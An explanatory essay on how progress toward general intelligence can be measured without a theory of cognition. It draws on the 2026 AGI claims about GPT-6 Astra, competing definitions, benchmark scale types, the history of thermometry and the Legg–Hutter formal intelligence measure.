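# Measuring and controlling progress toward general intelligence without a theory of cognition

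## What is the problem of measuring general intelligence without a theory of cognition?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with the breadth and level of ability of a human mind. Several companies say they aim to build one, and researchers publish test results meant to show how close they are. Ideally, researchers would derive the tests from a theory of cognition, which would explain the processes that produce intelligent behaviour and let them work out what a generally intelligent system should be able to do. There is no generally accepted theory of this kind for people or machines. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind acknowledge in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) that many debates about human cognition remain open, and that artificial systems probably have cognitive processes that people lack. Anyone who measures progress toward AGI therefore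 needs some other basis for choosing tests, interpreting scores and setting thresholds.

### The claims of September 2026

The lack of agreed grounds led to a public dispute after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that in a couple of years people might look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society, a research association, examined both statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence.

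Huang had used a definition in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how soon an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang replied that he thought AGI was already here, and added that Fridman had not required the company to keep its value. Few AI researchers accept that test, Fortune (March 2026) noted, because it is much narrower than the range of human cognitive skills that most definitions cover. Huang's September post no longer mentioned the billion-dollar company, as Fortune (September 2026) observed. Brockman told reporters that AGI was a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and left them to judge whether Astra qualified, though he personally thought it did, according to Goldstuck in *AI is now superior to humans*. OpenAI's launch page does not claim that Astra is AGI.

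The AGI Society then compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed. The first is Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to converse so well that a questioner cannot tell it from a person. The others include the coffee test (enter a stranger's home and make a cup of coffee), Nilsson's employment test (do the jobs that people do for pay), video games, robotics and driving.

The evidence is patchy. In one configuration, Astra scores close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. OpenAI reports 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and only 41.4% on AutomationBench, where a model has to complete a workflow with many steps. The Society could point only to earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace test, which a system passes by originating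 something its designers cannot account for. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* explains that the review also contains estimates, and that the Society found no comparable test for some abilities. Nobody has shown that Astra would fail the tests it has not taken. The Society separately considered OpenAI's proposed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI credits that proof to a stronger internal model, and Astra formalised and checked it.

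The Society's main finding was that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argued in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that the problem is more basic, because AGI has no definition stable enough to judge Astra against. She called this "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem".

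### One term, several definitions

People described artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it had that name. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Burnell and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can be used in essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. In 2001 Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined the term again as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel, which Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published in 2007. They described an AGI that has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, solves varied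 problems in varied contexts, and learns to solve problems it did not know about when it was created.

Of these two early definitions, only Gubrud's uses human beings as the standard. The one in Goertzel's book does not mention them, so a system much less or much more capable than a person could fit it. Goertzel still holds that "the human level is an arbitrary point", as he told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*.

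OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI economically, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this into two requirements, competence across many kinds of work and enough autonomy to do the work without a person directing each step. The definition has the merit of referring to something outside the laboratory, but Johnson objects that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. The threshold can therefore move while the system stays the same. If machines make translation nearly free, translation shrinks as a share of valuable work, and a system that excels at it is further from the threshold than before. OpenAI has a test in the spirit of its charter, GDPval, which consists of tasks from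 44 occupations. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that the company left GDPval out of the Astra launch materials, but concedes that even a high score would not have settled whether Astra is AGI, since the test's one-shot tasks are very different from a job that somebody holds for months.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, prefers to define AGI in terms of cognition rather than wages, as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. Requiring all of them is a demanding standard, and it presupposes a list of what those capabilities are.

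*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces the single line with two scales, one for how general a system is and one for how well it performs. Performance runs from "emerging", roughly the level of an unskilled person, through "competent" (at least the median skilled adult), "expert" (the 90th percentile) and "virtuoso" (the 99th) to "superhuman". Separate scales help distinguish a pocket calculator, which Musser describes as superhuman and narrow, from the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, gives generality so much weight that he dates AGI to those early models. Joscha Bach, one of the field's pioneers, says even today's systems don't qualify, because he thinks a truly intelligent system would learn far better from far less reading.

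Astra shows how a single system can satisfy one definition and fail another. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* announced that Astra meets, at the lowest of four stages, the definition that the consultancy had published 13 months earlier. Forrester's criteria are learning, collaboration and building tools. Its analysts admit that the learning they saw lasts only for a session and that collaboration is still unreliable, according to Diario TI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about language models, and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, use a list of ten very different tasks and count success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. Marcus estimated that Astra might manage one or two, as Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reported. Both verdicts are compatible with Astra's published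 scores, but neither is worth much as a measurement, because Forrester and Marcus each helped write the criteria they applied, and Marcus estimated Astra's performance instead of testing it.

### What a theory of cognition would supply

A driving examiner watches someone drive for half an hour and then licenses them to drive for decades. The examiner doesn't need to test whether they would recognise a child running into the street, because people who can merge into traffic and park nearly always can. This inference relies mostly on what the examiner already knows about how similar human drivers are, and very little on what they saw during the test.

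With an accepted theory of cognition, a tester could identify which tasks matter for assessing a new kind of mind, because they draw on processes that much of its other behaviour depends on. The tester could also work out how its abilities combine and what success on one task implies about untried tasks.

People with brain damage can lose the use of words and still do mathematics, play chess or compose music, so language is a distinct faculty in humans. Agüera y Arcas maintains, in the interview with Musser, that language models have no clean separation between linguistic ability and reasoning, and that mastering language makes everything else achievable. If he is right, fluent conversation is much stronger evidence of general ability in a machine than in a person, but if he is wrong it may be weaker evidence, since a machine could be fluent without the understanding that normally comes with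 fluency in people. Deciding between these possibilities requires knowing how the model produces its sentences, which its conversation alone does not reveal.

How abilities combine matters when giving a system an overall score. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning and reasoning, and propose to report a system's standing on each relative to a sample of people. A system could score at the 95th percentile on nine of the faculties and the 5th on learning. Its average percentile would be 86 and its lowest would be 5. Which number describes the system better depends on whether strength in other faculties can make up for weak learning. Burnell and colleagues suspect that it often cannot, and expect a serious weakness in any one faculty to prevent a system from doing some ordinary human tasks. They present this as a hypothesis and the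 whole scheme as a practical starting point. Musser notes, however, that language models can use other software to compensate for their weaknesses.

### Three gaps

Without a theory of cognition, three separate things are missing, and supplying one may not help with the others.

The most obvious problem is not knowing what to measure. Most AI testing uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a hundred arithmetic problems worth one point each. Each problem is called an item. Without a theory, people tend to choose items by habit, convenience or fashion. Problems with an answer key are easy to grade, so there are many of them. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available benchmarks for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). Ideas of intelligence also change over time. The psychologist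 Anna Ivanova remarks in IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* that knowing many facts was a hallmark of intelligence before encyclopedias and the internet, and that people now prize the ability to handle new problems. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales suspects that no single test will ever be enough, because the intelligence being tested is meant to be general.

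Testers also have to decide what a score means. They usually want to measure a construct, an attribute such as arithmetic ability that they can't observe directly and have to infer from behaviour. The horse Clever Hans appeared to have arithmetic ability because he gave correct answers to sums, but he was responding to nonverbal cues from the people around him. IEEE Spectrum also warns of the reverse error, in which a test taker looks stupid only because the procedure is unfamiliar. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that people who say AGI is already here confuse performance on individual tasks with intelligence at large. A high score on a mathematics test does not by itself refute them, because they dispute what such a score implies about anything beyond mathematics.

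Even a direct comparison with people depends on which people are chosen. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues would use a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, while the percentiles in *Levels of AGI* refer to skilled adults. A system could draft a contract better than most of the first group but worse than nearly every lawyer in the second.

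The machine's test conditions matter as much. One of them is the harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another that preserved its reasoning between requests. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting a model with what its tools add to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, because that is what people will use.

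Some researchers look beyond individual scores by estimating a latent ability, a number that a statistical model assigns to a system to explain its pattern of successes and failures. A chess rating, for example, is inferred from a player's past results, which it helps explain, and predicts how the player will do against a new opponent. If an AI system solves nearly all the easy items in a collection, half of the medium ones and hardly any of the hard ones, the model places its ability at about the medium level. The pattern of results could look the same whether or not this number corresponds to anything inside the system.

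Finally, nobody knows where to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a law or policy requires some action. An engineer can set a maximum load for a bridge because the theory of materials predicts when steel will give way. There is no comparable theory for setting a capability threshold. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the human median on all ten faculties and another at the 99th percentile on all ten. Either could serve as a threshold, and so could eight tasks out of ten, but no known change in what a system can do coincides with any of them. Better tests would show more exactly where a system stands relative to a threshold, but they wouldn't give a reason for putting the threshold there.

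The idea of AGI can still be useful despite these problems. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that a vague destination can give a clear direction from far away, and that the vagueness matters more as one gets close. For example, if a traveller's estimate of a city's centre is 5 kilometres too far to one side, their heading will be off by about half a degree from 500 kilometres away and about 27 degrees from 10 kilometres away.

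The argument assumes that the rival definitions differ little compared with how far systems still are from meeting any of them. For most of the term's history that was reasonable. In 1997, when the celebrated machine was a chess computer, Gubrud's definition and Hassabis's would both have led researchers to build systems that can do more than play chess. But the assumption never held for every definition. OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI by a profit target, which a company could in principle reach by selling something quite narrow. For a system like Astra, the remaining definitions now call for different tests. Under the charter's definition, the next thing to find out is whether Astra can hold down a job for months, and under the cognitive one, whether it can learn and remember as people do.

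## Can something be measured before it is understood?

People began measuring temperature with thermometers around 1600, but physicists had no sound theory of heat until the 1850s. The philosopher Hasok Chang reconstructed how this was possible in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), and some AI researchers now cite his book as a precedent. If physicists could measure temperature before they could explain it, perhaps researchers can do the same with general intelligence.

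### The circle

A thermometer shows the height of a column of fluid. To convert heights into temperatures, its maker has to know how the fluid expands as it warms, including whether it expands by the same amount for every degree. The obvious test is to compare the column with the true temperature, but that takes a thermometer the maker already trusts. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, states the problem generally. Someone wants to know a quantity X but can observe only Y, so they need a law that converts Y into X, and they can't check the law without knowing X independently. AI testers have the same problem when they use a benchmark score (Y) to measure reasoning ability (X).

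A thermometer's reading depends heavily on the fluid inside it. Suppose three thermometers, filled with mercury, alcohol and water, are each marked 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at its boiling point, with even divisions between. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26.

In 1772, the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc mixed hot and cold water in known proportions and compared the temperature he calculated for the mixture with the readings of thermometers filled with different liquids. His scale ran from 0 for melting ice to 80 for boiling water. At a calculated 40, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so De Luc concluded that mercury was the right liquid for thermometers. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming. John Dalton thought real mixtures were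 hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy thought they were cooler. Both argued from theories that heat was a fluid called caloric, as many chemists then believed. Nobody could test these theories without a thermometer, and caloric later turned out not to exist.

### From touch to an absolute scale

The measurement of temperature began with the sense of touch. Early experimenters had thermoscopes, which show whether something has become hotter or colder but give no number. They accepted these instruments because the fluid generally moved the right way when things felt hotter. Once they trusted the thermoscope, they could use it to correct touch. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both into lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but the thermoscope shows a single state.

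To compare instruments in different cities, experimenters needed fixed points, states of matter that are always equally hot. Boiling water seemed to be one, but when the Royal Society appointed a committee on thermometry in 1776, the boiling points marked on the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit, according to Granados Mateo in *How scientists made temperature measurable*. The differences were partly due to air pressure and the manner of boiling. De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air, after which the water reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. Henry Cavendish recommended holding the thermometer in the steam instead of the water, because steam indicates the ordinary boiling point much more consistently. Chang concludes that fixed points "must be manufactured" if nature does not supply defensible ones.

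Fixing two points on a temperature scale does not determine the readings between them. In the 1840s the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault stopped asking which thermometer was right and tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, which required no theory of heat. A real property has only one value in a given situation, so a type of instrument that gives several values cannot be measuring it correctly. Regnault made mercury thermometers from different kinds of glass. When an air thermometer read 350°, the mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5° and the one made of ordinary glass read 354°. He then varied the density of the air inside air thermometers, and up to about 340° their readings never differed by more than 0.3°.

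Regnault's test could rule out an instrument but could not prove one correct, because all air thermometers might have been wrong in the same way. A thermometer filled with a sulphurous gas differed from the air thermometer by almost 3° at about 320°. If two types had each passed the test but disagreed, Regnault would have had no way to choose between them.

The air thermometer's scale also depended on how one substance behaves. In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, called it "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference". He wanted a scale that was independent of any substance, and he based one on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. Carnot had shown that the work a perfect engine gets from a given quantity of heat depends only on the two temperatures between which the heat passes, not on whether the engine runs on steam or air. Thomson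 therefore defined a degree as the drop in temperature over which one unit of heat always yields the same amount of work.

James Joule then convinced him that an engine converts some of its heat into work instead of merely passing it on, and in 1854 Thomson changed the definition to

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

where Q₁ is the heat a perfect engine takes in at temperature T₁ and Q₂ is the heat it gives out at T₂. If it takes in 400 units and gives out 300, the two temperatures are in the ratio 4 to 3. The two definitions give quite different numbers. What the air thermometer marks as 200° comes out at about 180° on the 1848 scale. On the 1854 scale, counted from the freezing point, it is within a fifth of a degree of 200. Regnault had picked an excellent instrument, but nobody could have known how good it was until the theory arrived.

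Nobody can build a perfect engine either, so the new scale still had to be connected to real thermometers. An ideal gas would show absolute temperature exactly, but real gases deviate from the ideal, and the formula for the deviation itself contains the absolute temperature. The NYU notes describe how Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier dealt with this in 1887. They wrote the law for a real gas as pv = (1 − φ)RT, where p is pressure, v is volume, R is a constant, T is absolute temperature and φ is the deviation. One first treats the air thermometer's readings as absolute temperatures and uses them to estimate φ. One then uses φ to correct the readings, estimates φ again from the corrected readings, and repeats these steps for as long as they help. The procedure works only if the corrections keep shrinking, which they do here because φ is small, about 0.1% at the melting point of ice.

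Chang calls the whole pattern epistemic iteration. It consists of "successive stages of knowledge, each building on the preceding one", and each stage serves some aim of inquiry, such as precision, better than the last. A new stage may enrich the old one, as numbers enriched the thermoscope, or it may correct it. Chang's example of correction, in the NYU notes on his later chapters, is that he can see the scratches on his glasses while looking through them. He judges progress by virtues such as accuracy, consistency and scope. Closeness to the truth can't serve as a criterion, because nobody can compare a measurement directly with the truth.

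### "Model B is twice as intelligent as model A"

Before 1848, people developed temperature measurement almost entirely without a correct theory of heat, but what they could say about temperature changed a great deal during that time. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how far one can change the numbers without changing what they mean.

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers matters. *Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence* (Mathew, Wang and colleagues, 2025) quotes Kelvin's own example, the hardness of minerals. Diamond cuts ruby and ruby cuts quartz, so they can be numbered 3, 2 and 1, or just as well 100, 7 and 1, and it makes no sense to ask how much harder diamond is. An interval scale such as Celsius also allows differences to be compared, so the step from 10° to 20° equals the step from 20° to 30°. But its zero is arbitrary, so 20°C is not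 twice as hot as 10°C, and in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68° and 50°. A ratio scale has a true zero and only its unit is arbitrary, so one value can be twice another. By Kelvin's second definition of temperature, 400 kelvins is twice 200 kelvins, which means that a perfect engine working between them gives out half the heat it takes in.

Touch and thermoscopes could only rank temperatures. Fixed points and Regnault's tests gave numbers that other laboratories could reproduce, but which steps on the scale counted as equal was still set by convention. Thomson's two definitions of temperature rank all temperatures in the same order but differ on which steps are equal. Without a theory, people could measure temperature reproducibly, but they could not establish that one temperature was twice another.

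Suppose model A solves 40 items on a benchmark of 100 and model B solves 80, twice as many. If we add 100 easy items that both models solve, the totals become 140 and 180, so B is only 29% ahead although neither model has changed. If we instead count mistakes on the original benchmark, A makes 60 and B makes 20, so B looks three times as good. None of these ratios is a ratio of intelligence. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) treats a leaderboard as an ordinal scale, and an estimate of latent ability as at best an interval scale with an arbitrary zero. Training time and energy use are on ratio scales, so "B took twice as much electricity to train" is meaningful.

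Even ranking models by intelligence requires that the comparisons between them be consistent. Three models might finish in the order A, B, C on one test; C, A, B on a second; and B, C, A on a third. A then beats B on two of the three tests, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. If "more intelligent" means "better on most tests", these models can't be ranked, and no single number can represent how they compare. Perrier lists such cases among the main obstacles to a general scale of AI capability.

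### Defining intelligence by the test

One response to the circle is to deny that a quantity is anything beyond what its instrument measures. The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) that "intelligence is what the tests test", and he saw no other starting point for a rigorous discussion. In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman made this a general doctrine, operationalism, which holds that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations used to measure it.

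If this reasoning applied to thermometers, mercury and alcohol thermometers would measure two different quantities, each perfectly, and their disagreement would need no explanation. Regnault would have had no reason to reject any instrument. Similarly, every AI benchmark would define its own intelligence, so no benchmark could be wrong.

A second problem, which Boring himself saw, is that people keep taking "intelligence" in its ordinary sense. Army tests had put the average "mental age" of Americans at about fourteen, and the public was alarmed, thinking this meant the average adult had the mind of a fourteen-year-old. Boring replied that the figure described only what the tests tested, and that some competent army surgeons had low ratings. He wished psychologists had picked a more technical term.

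His definition was also less dogmatic than the slogan. He meant it to hold only "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition", and expected to extend it by correlating test results with other abilities. This is close to Chang's iteration. Thermometry also started from an instrument, which did no harm because the work did not stop there.

### Is intelligence a quantity at all?

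Joel Michell, an Australian psychologist, has pressed a more basic objection since the 1990s. He argues that psychologists never tested whether mental attributes are quantities, which is an empirical question. Lengths are quantities because they add up, which can be checked by laying two rods end to end beside a third. Other attributes may have an order without having amounts. For example, a colonel outranks a captain, but the difference between them isn't an amount of rank. Michell says psychologists avoided the issue by adopting Stevens's broad definition of measurement as the assignment of numerals according to a rule, which almost any scoring procedure satisfies.

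The journalist Walter Lippmann had complained of something similar a year before Boring's article. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, Lippmann (1922) observed that people have learned to isolate length and weight, whether in soldiers, bricks or chlorine molecules, and he thought an intelligence test was a quite different sort of measure. His examples matter more now that testers want one scale for people and machines.

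Temperatures don't add up in Michell's simple way either. Pour together two cups of water at 50° and you have two cups at 50°. Physicists reached the quantity indirectly, through heat and work, and psychology has an indirect route of its own, which Perrier suggests for AI. R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published it in 1964 under the name of additive conjoint measurement. Let A, B and C stand for the unknown abilities of three models, and x, y and z for the unknown easiness of three tasks, and suppose that performance depends on the sum of the two. Nobody can observe the abilities, but anyone can observe which model does better on which task. If model A does at least as well on task y as model B does on task x, and B does at least as well on z as C does on y, then

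A + y ≥ B + x and B + z ≥ C + y

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling common terms gives A + z ≥ C + x, so A should do at least as well on task z as C does on task x. Researchers can test this prediction. If it keeps failing, no additive scores will fit the results, and claims of equal intervals are unjustified. If it holds over many models and tasks, that is evidence of a quantity. The philosopher Thalos distinguishes between certifying that something can be measured on a given scale and justifying a particular reading. She argues that certification comes before theory, though not always earlier in time.

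In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out that many scales rest on consensus, and they see no objection in principle to measuring cognitive abilities the same way. The founders of the metric system chose a ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator as their metre, and their successors refined it. Romero and colleagues set a task's level at −log p, where p is the share of the world's population that could do it and the base of the logarithm can be chosen. With base 10, a task that one person in a hundred can do is at level 2, and one that only one in ten thousand can do is at level 4.

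Romero and colleagues call this a ratio scale, and it has a real zero, the task that everybody can do. But the levels measure how few people can do a task, so a level 4 task doesn't necessarily take twice as much ability as a level 2 task. People can agree on a unit, which answers the complaint that it is arbitrary, but the people who chose the metre already knew that lengths add up. The calibration is also slightly circular. No one has tested the whole world, so Romero and colleagues use a language model to extrapolate from the groups that have taken a test, which means that an AI system helps to calibrate the scale for AI systems. They check the extrapolation against groups whose results they know.

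### A target that moves

Critics of the analogy also object that temperature was one quantity in a stable world. But it was less clear then than it is now that temperature was one quantity. De Luc treated equal additions of heat as equal steps of temperature, and it took long work on specific and latent heat to separate how hot a body is from how much heat it has absorbed. Careful attempts to measure "intelligence" may likewise show that it is several attributes, and learning this would be progress.

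The second half is harder to answer. Measuring the melting point of ice does not change it, but AI developers study the benchmarks and train their systems to do better on them. A higher score may therefore mean greater ability or only better preparation, and an item that was hard last year may be easy this year for reasons that have little to do with the ability it was meant to measure. Perrier adds that systems also change when their developers fine-tune them, whereas measurement normally requires the thing being measured to stay roughly the same, as it did for Regnault, who could repeat his measurements on the same air at the same pressure.

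Mathew and colleagues hope to build more reliable reference points. They compare language models with steam engines, which ran for about a century before thermodynamics explained their limits. They study puzzles in which a player has to sort coloured shapes into buckets by a hidden rule. The pieces lie in different places in every game, so a tester can present one rule many times and a memorised answer won't help. A rule's difficulty could then be measured as the median number of examples people need before they can apply it with few errors. Mathew and colleagues don't expect to rank rules on a single scale of difficulty, as minerals are ranked by hardness. A developer could also still produce a specialist by training a system on thousands of hidden-rule puzzles.

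### A proposed measurement theory for AI

Perrier proposes to address all these difficulties with a general theory of measurement for AI, which would make results from different laboratories comparable and let engineers use them in risk calculations. The theory would combine existing bodies of work. One is the representational theory of measurement, which treats measurement as assigning numbers to things in a way that preserves the relations between them, so that a system at least as capable as another gets a number at least as large. Perrier uses measure theory, the mathematics underlying probability, to define an "AI observable" as a measurable function from a system's possible states to the real numbers. Direct measurements would rely on metrology, the science of units and calibration, and indirect ones on psychometrics, the statistics of mental testing. Perrier divides an AI system into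 five layers: hardware, system software, the model, its behaviour and its social setting. An engineer can read the hardware's power consumption off a meter, but has to infer something like cooperation in the social layer.

The most useful part is the requirement that anyone who makes a claim about a measurement state four things: which objects and relations it concerns, what kind of numbers it uses, how the objects and relations map onto the numbers, and which changes to the numbers would preserve their meaning. Someone who claims that model B is twice as intelligent as model A would have trouble with the fourth. "Twice" stays true only if all the scores are multiplied by a constant, so they would have to explain why squaring the scores, which leaves the ranking unchanged, would be a mistake.

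Perrier's proposal is so far an outline without measurements, and its mathematical definition excludes very little. For example, the average number of commas in a model's answers is a measurable function. Perrier does not claim that mathematics alone can show which observables matter. He hypothesizes that AI systems have stable attributes behind their scores, and would count consistent and predictive results as evidence for them. Until the 1850s, temperature was supported only by evidence of this kind.

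### When it has worked

Measurement ran ahead of theory in thermometry under particular conditions, and each of the methods for measuring AI can be held against them.

- There was a rough judgement to start from. Touch was unreliable, but it separated hot from cold well enough for people to choose their first instruments.
- Other people could reproduce the reference points, because experimenters had learned which details mattered (the pressure, the vessel, the steam) and wrote them down.
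- Instruments of one type gave the same reading when Regnault changed something that should have made no difference. For an AI test this might be the wording of the items or the harness.
- Instruments of different types agreed where their ranges overlapped. Claude Pouillet found the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, a thermocouple and alcohol thermometers, and all of them put it near −40°C. Agreement has its limits as evidence, though. When the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by the shrinkage of clay, his critics' rival standards were as poorly established as his, and "their main strength was in their agreement with each other", as the NYU notes quote Chang.
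- The thing being measured did not change in response to the measuring.
- People could let a later instrument overrule an earlier one. A field that has tied its definition, its money or its laws to the first instrument will find this difficult.

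## Can a formal definition of intelligence replace a theory of cognition?

Perhaps intelligence can be defined exactly enough to measure even if nobody can explain it. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, start by admitting that "nobody really knows what intelligence is". They identified what definitions by well-known psychologists had in common and condensed it into one sentence: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of the sentence mathematically.

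An agent is anything that receives signals and chooses actions, and an environment is whatever it acts on, from a game of tic-tac-toe to a large and complex world. At each step the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses an action. Legg and Hutter use rewards, as people do when they train dogs, because they can't assume that every agent understands language. The agent doesn't know the rules at the start and has to find out what brings rewards. Its score in an environment, V, is its expected total reward there. Legg and Hutter allow only environments where the total reward is at most 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1.

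The "wide range" consists of every environment that a computer program could generate. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have equal weight, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simple ones. They take the idea from intelligence tests. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, and its next number is 58. The people who set the test count 10 as correct because it follows from a simpler rule, which is the principle known as Occam's razor. To measure simplicity, Legg and Hutter use K, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. The weight of an environment is 2^(−K), so each additional bit halves it. The intelligence of an agent π is then

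Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ.

The formula ranks some familiar cases sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. So does Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because chess is only one environment and not a very simple one. A program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off after which observations beats the random agent in almost every environment, and a program that remembers one step further back does better still. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had designed earlier, ranks highest. This is weak evidence for the measure, though, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from a ranking of agents in which AIXI already came first, as the longer *Universal Intelligence* (2007) explains. They could not say without experiments where a human would rank.

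### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter therefore have to choose a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and measure K relative to it.

Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. On one machine the maze has K = 2 and the card game has K = 3, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 at cards, while agent B earns 0.5 and 0.9. Their scores are

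A: 0.9/4 + 0.2/8 = 0.25
B: 0.5/4 + 0.9/8 = 0.2375

so A is slightly more intelligent. On another machine the card game might have the shorter program. If we swap the two values of K, we get

A: 0.9/8 + 0.2/4 = 0.1625
B: 0.5/8 + 0.9/4 = 0.2875

and B is well ahead. Neither agent has changed. A led only because the first machine made mazes simpler than card games, and whoever chose the machine settled that before testing anyone.

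Changing the machine changes K by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one machine's language into the other's. But because K is an exponent, a difference of 10 bits can multiply a weight by about 1,000. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine could reorder agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if both machines were simple.

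*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that, without such a proviso, any agent that a computer can run can be made to score as close to the maximum as one likes by choosing the right reference machine, even an agent that does nothing. Suppose the example had a third environment, with K = 1 and so a weight of 1/2, that gives a total reward of 1 to an agent that never acts and nothing to any other. An inert agent that gets no reward from the maze or the cards would now score 0.5, twice as much as A. Conversely, AIXI can score close to the minimum if the tester uses a different machine from the one its designer used. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped propose, is "entirely subjective".

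Leike and Hutter call contrived machines like this unnatural, but nobody has a good definition of a natural machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rate machines by how briefly they can simulate one another, but the stable set of ratings he was looking for does not exist. One could also require a machine to have short translators to and from some machine that everybody accepts, but people would first have to agree on that machine.

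A formal definition also has to weight the environments in which agents are tested. Suppose we drop the weights and call one agent better than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent is then better than any other. For any two agents that behave differently, there is an environment that rewards the first agent's choice at the point where they diverge and punishes the second's, and another that does the reverse. So someone has to decide which environments count for more. A theory of cognition would give grounds for that decision. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't, because the weights must be chosen before it can produce a score.

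### Versions that a computer can run

Even with an agreed reference machine, nobody could calculate Υ, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggested replacing K with a measure that counts a program's running time as well as its length, such as Leonid Levin's Kt. José Hernández-Orallo had already used Kt to build the C-Test, a test of sequence puzzles that people have taken. Its puzzles are static, whereas Legg and Hutter wanted an agent to learn by acting. Legg and Joel Veness published an approximation of the full measure in 2013. Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe's Anytime Universal Intelligence Test generates interactive environments automatically and suits agents that work at very different speeds. These versions avoid the impossible calculation, but their designers still have to choose which environments to generate and how often.

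Newer mathematical definitions still require that choice. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) defines intelligence by how much a system raises the probability of outcomes that are valid but would otherwise be rare. If such outcomes have probability δ when the system does nothing and P when it acts, its score is (P − δ)/δ. A system that makes a one-in-a-thousand outcome happen half the time scores 499. Under a different assumption about what would have happened anyway, δ might be one in a hundred, and the same system would score 49. For a language model, one also has to define valid text, which could mean text that is grammatical, coherent, factual or relevant. Chattopadhyay says explicitly that the baseline, the standard of validity and the level of detail have to be fixed first.

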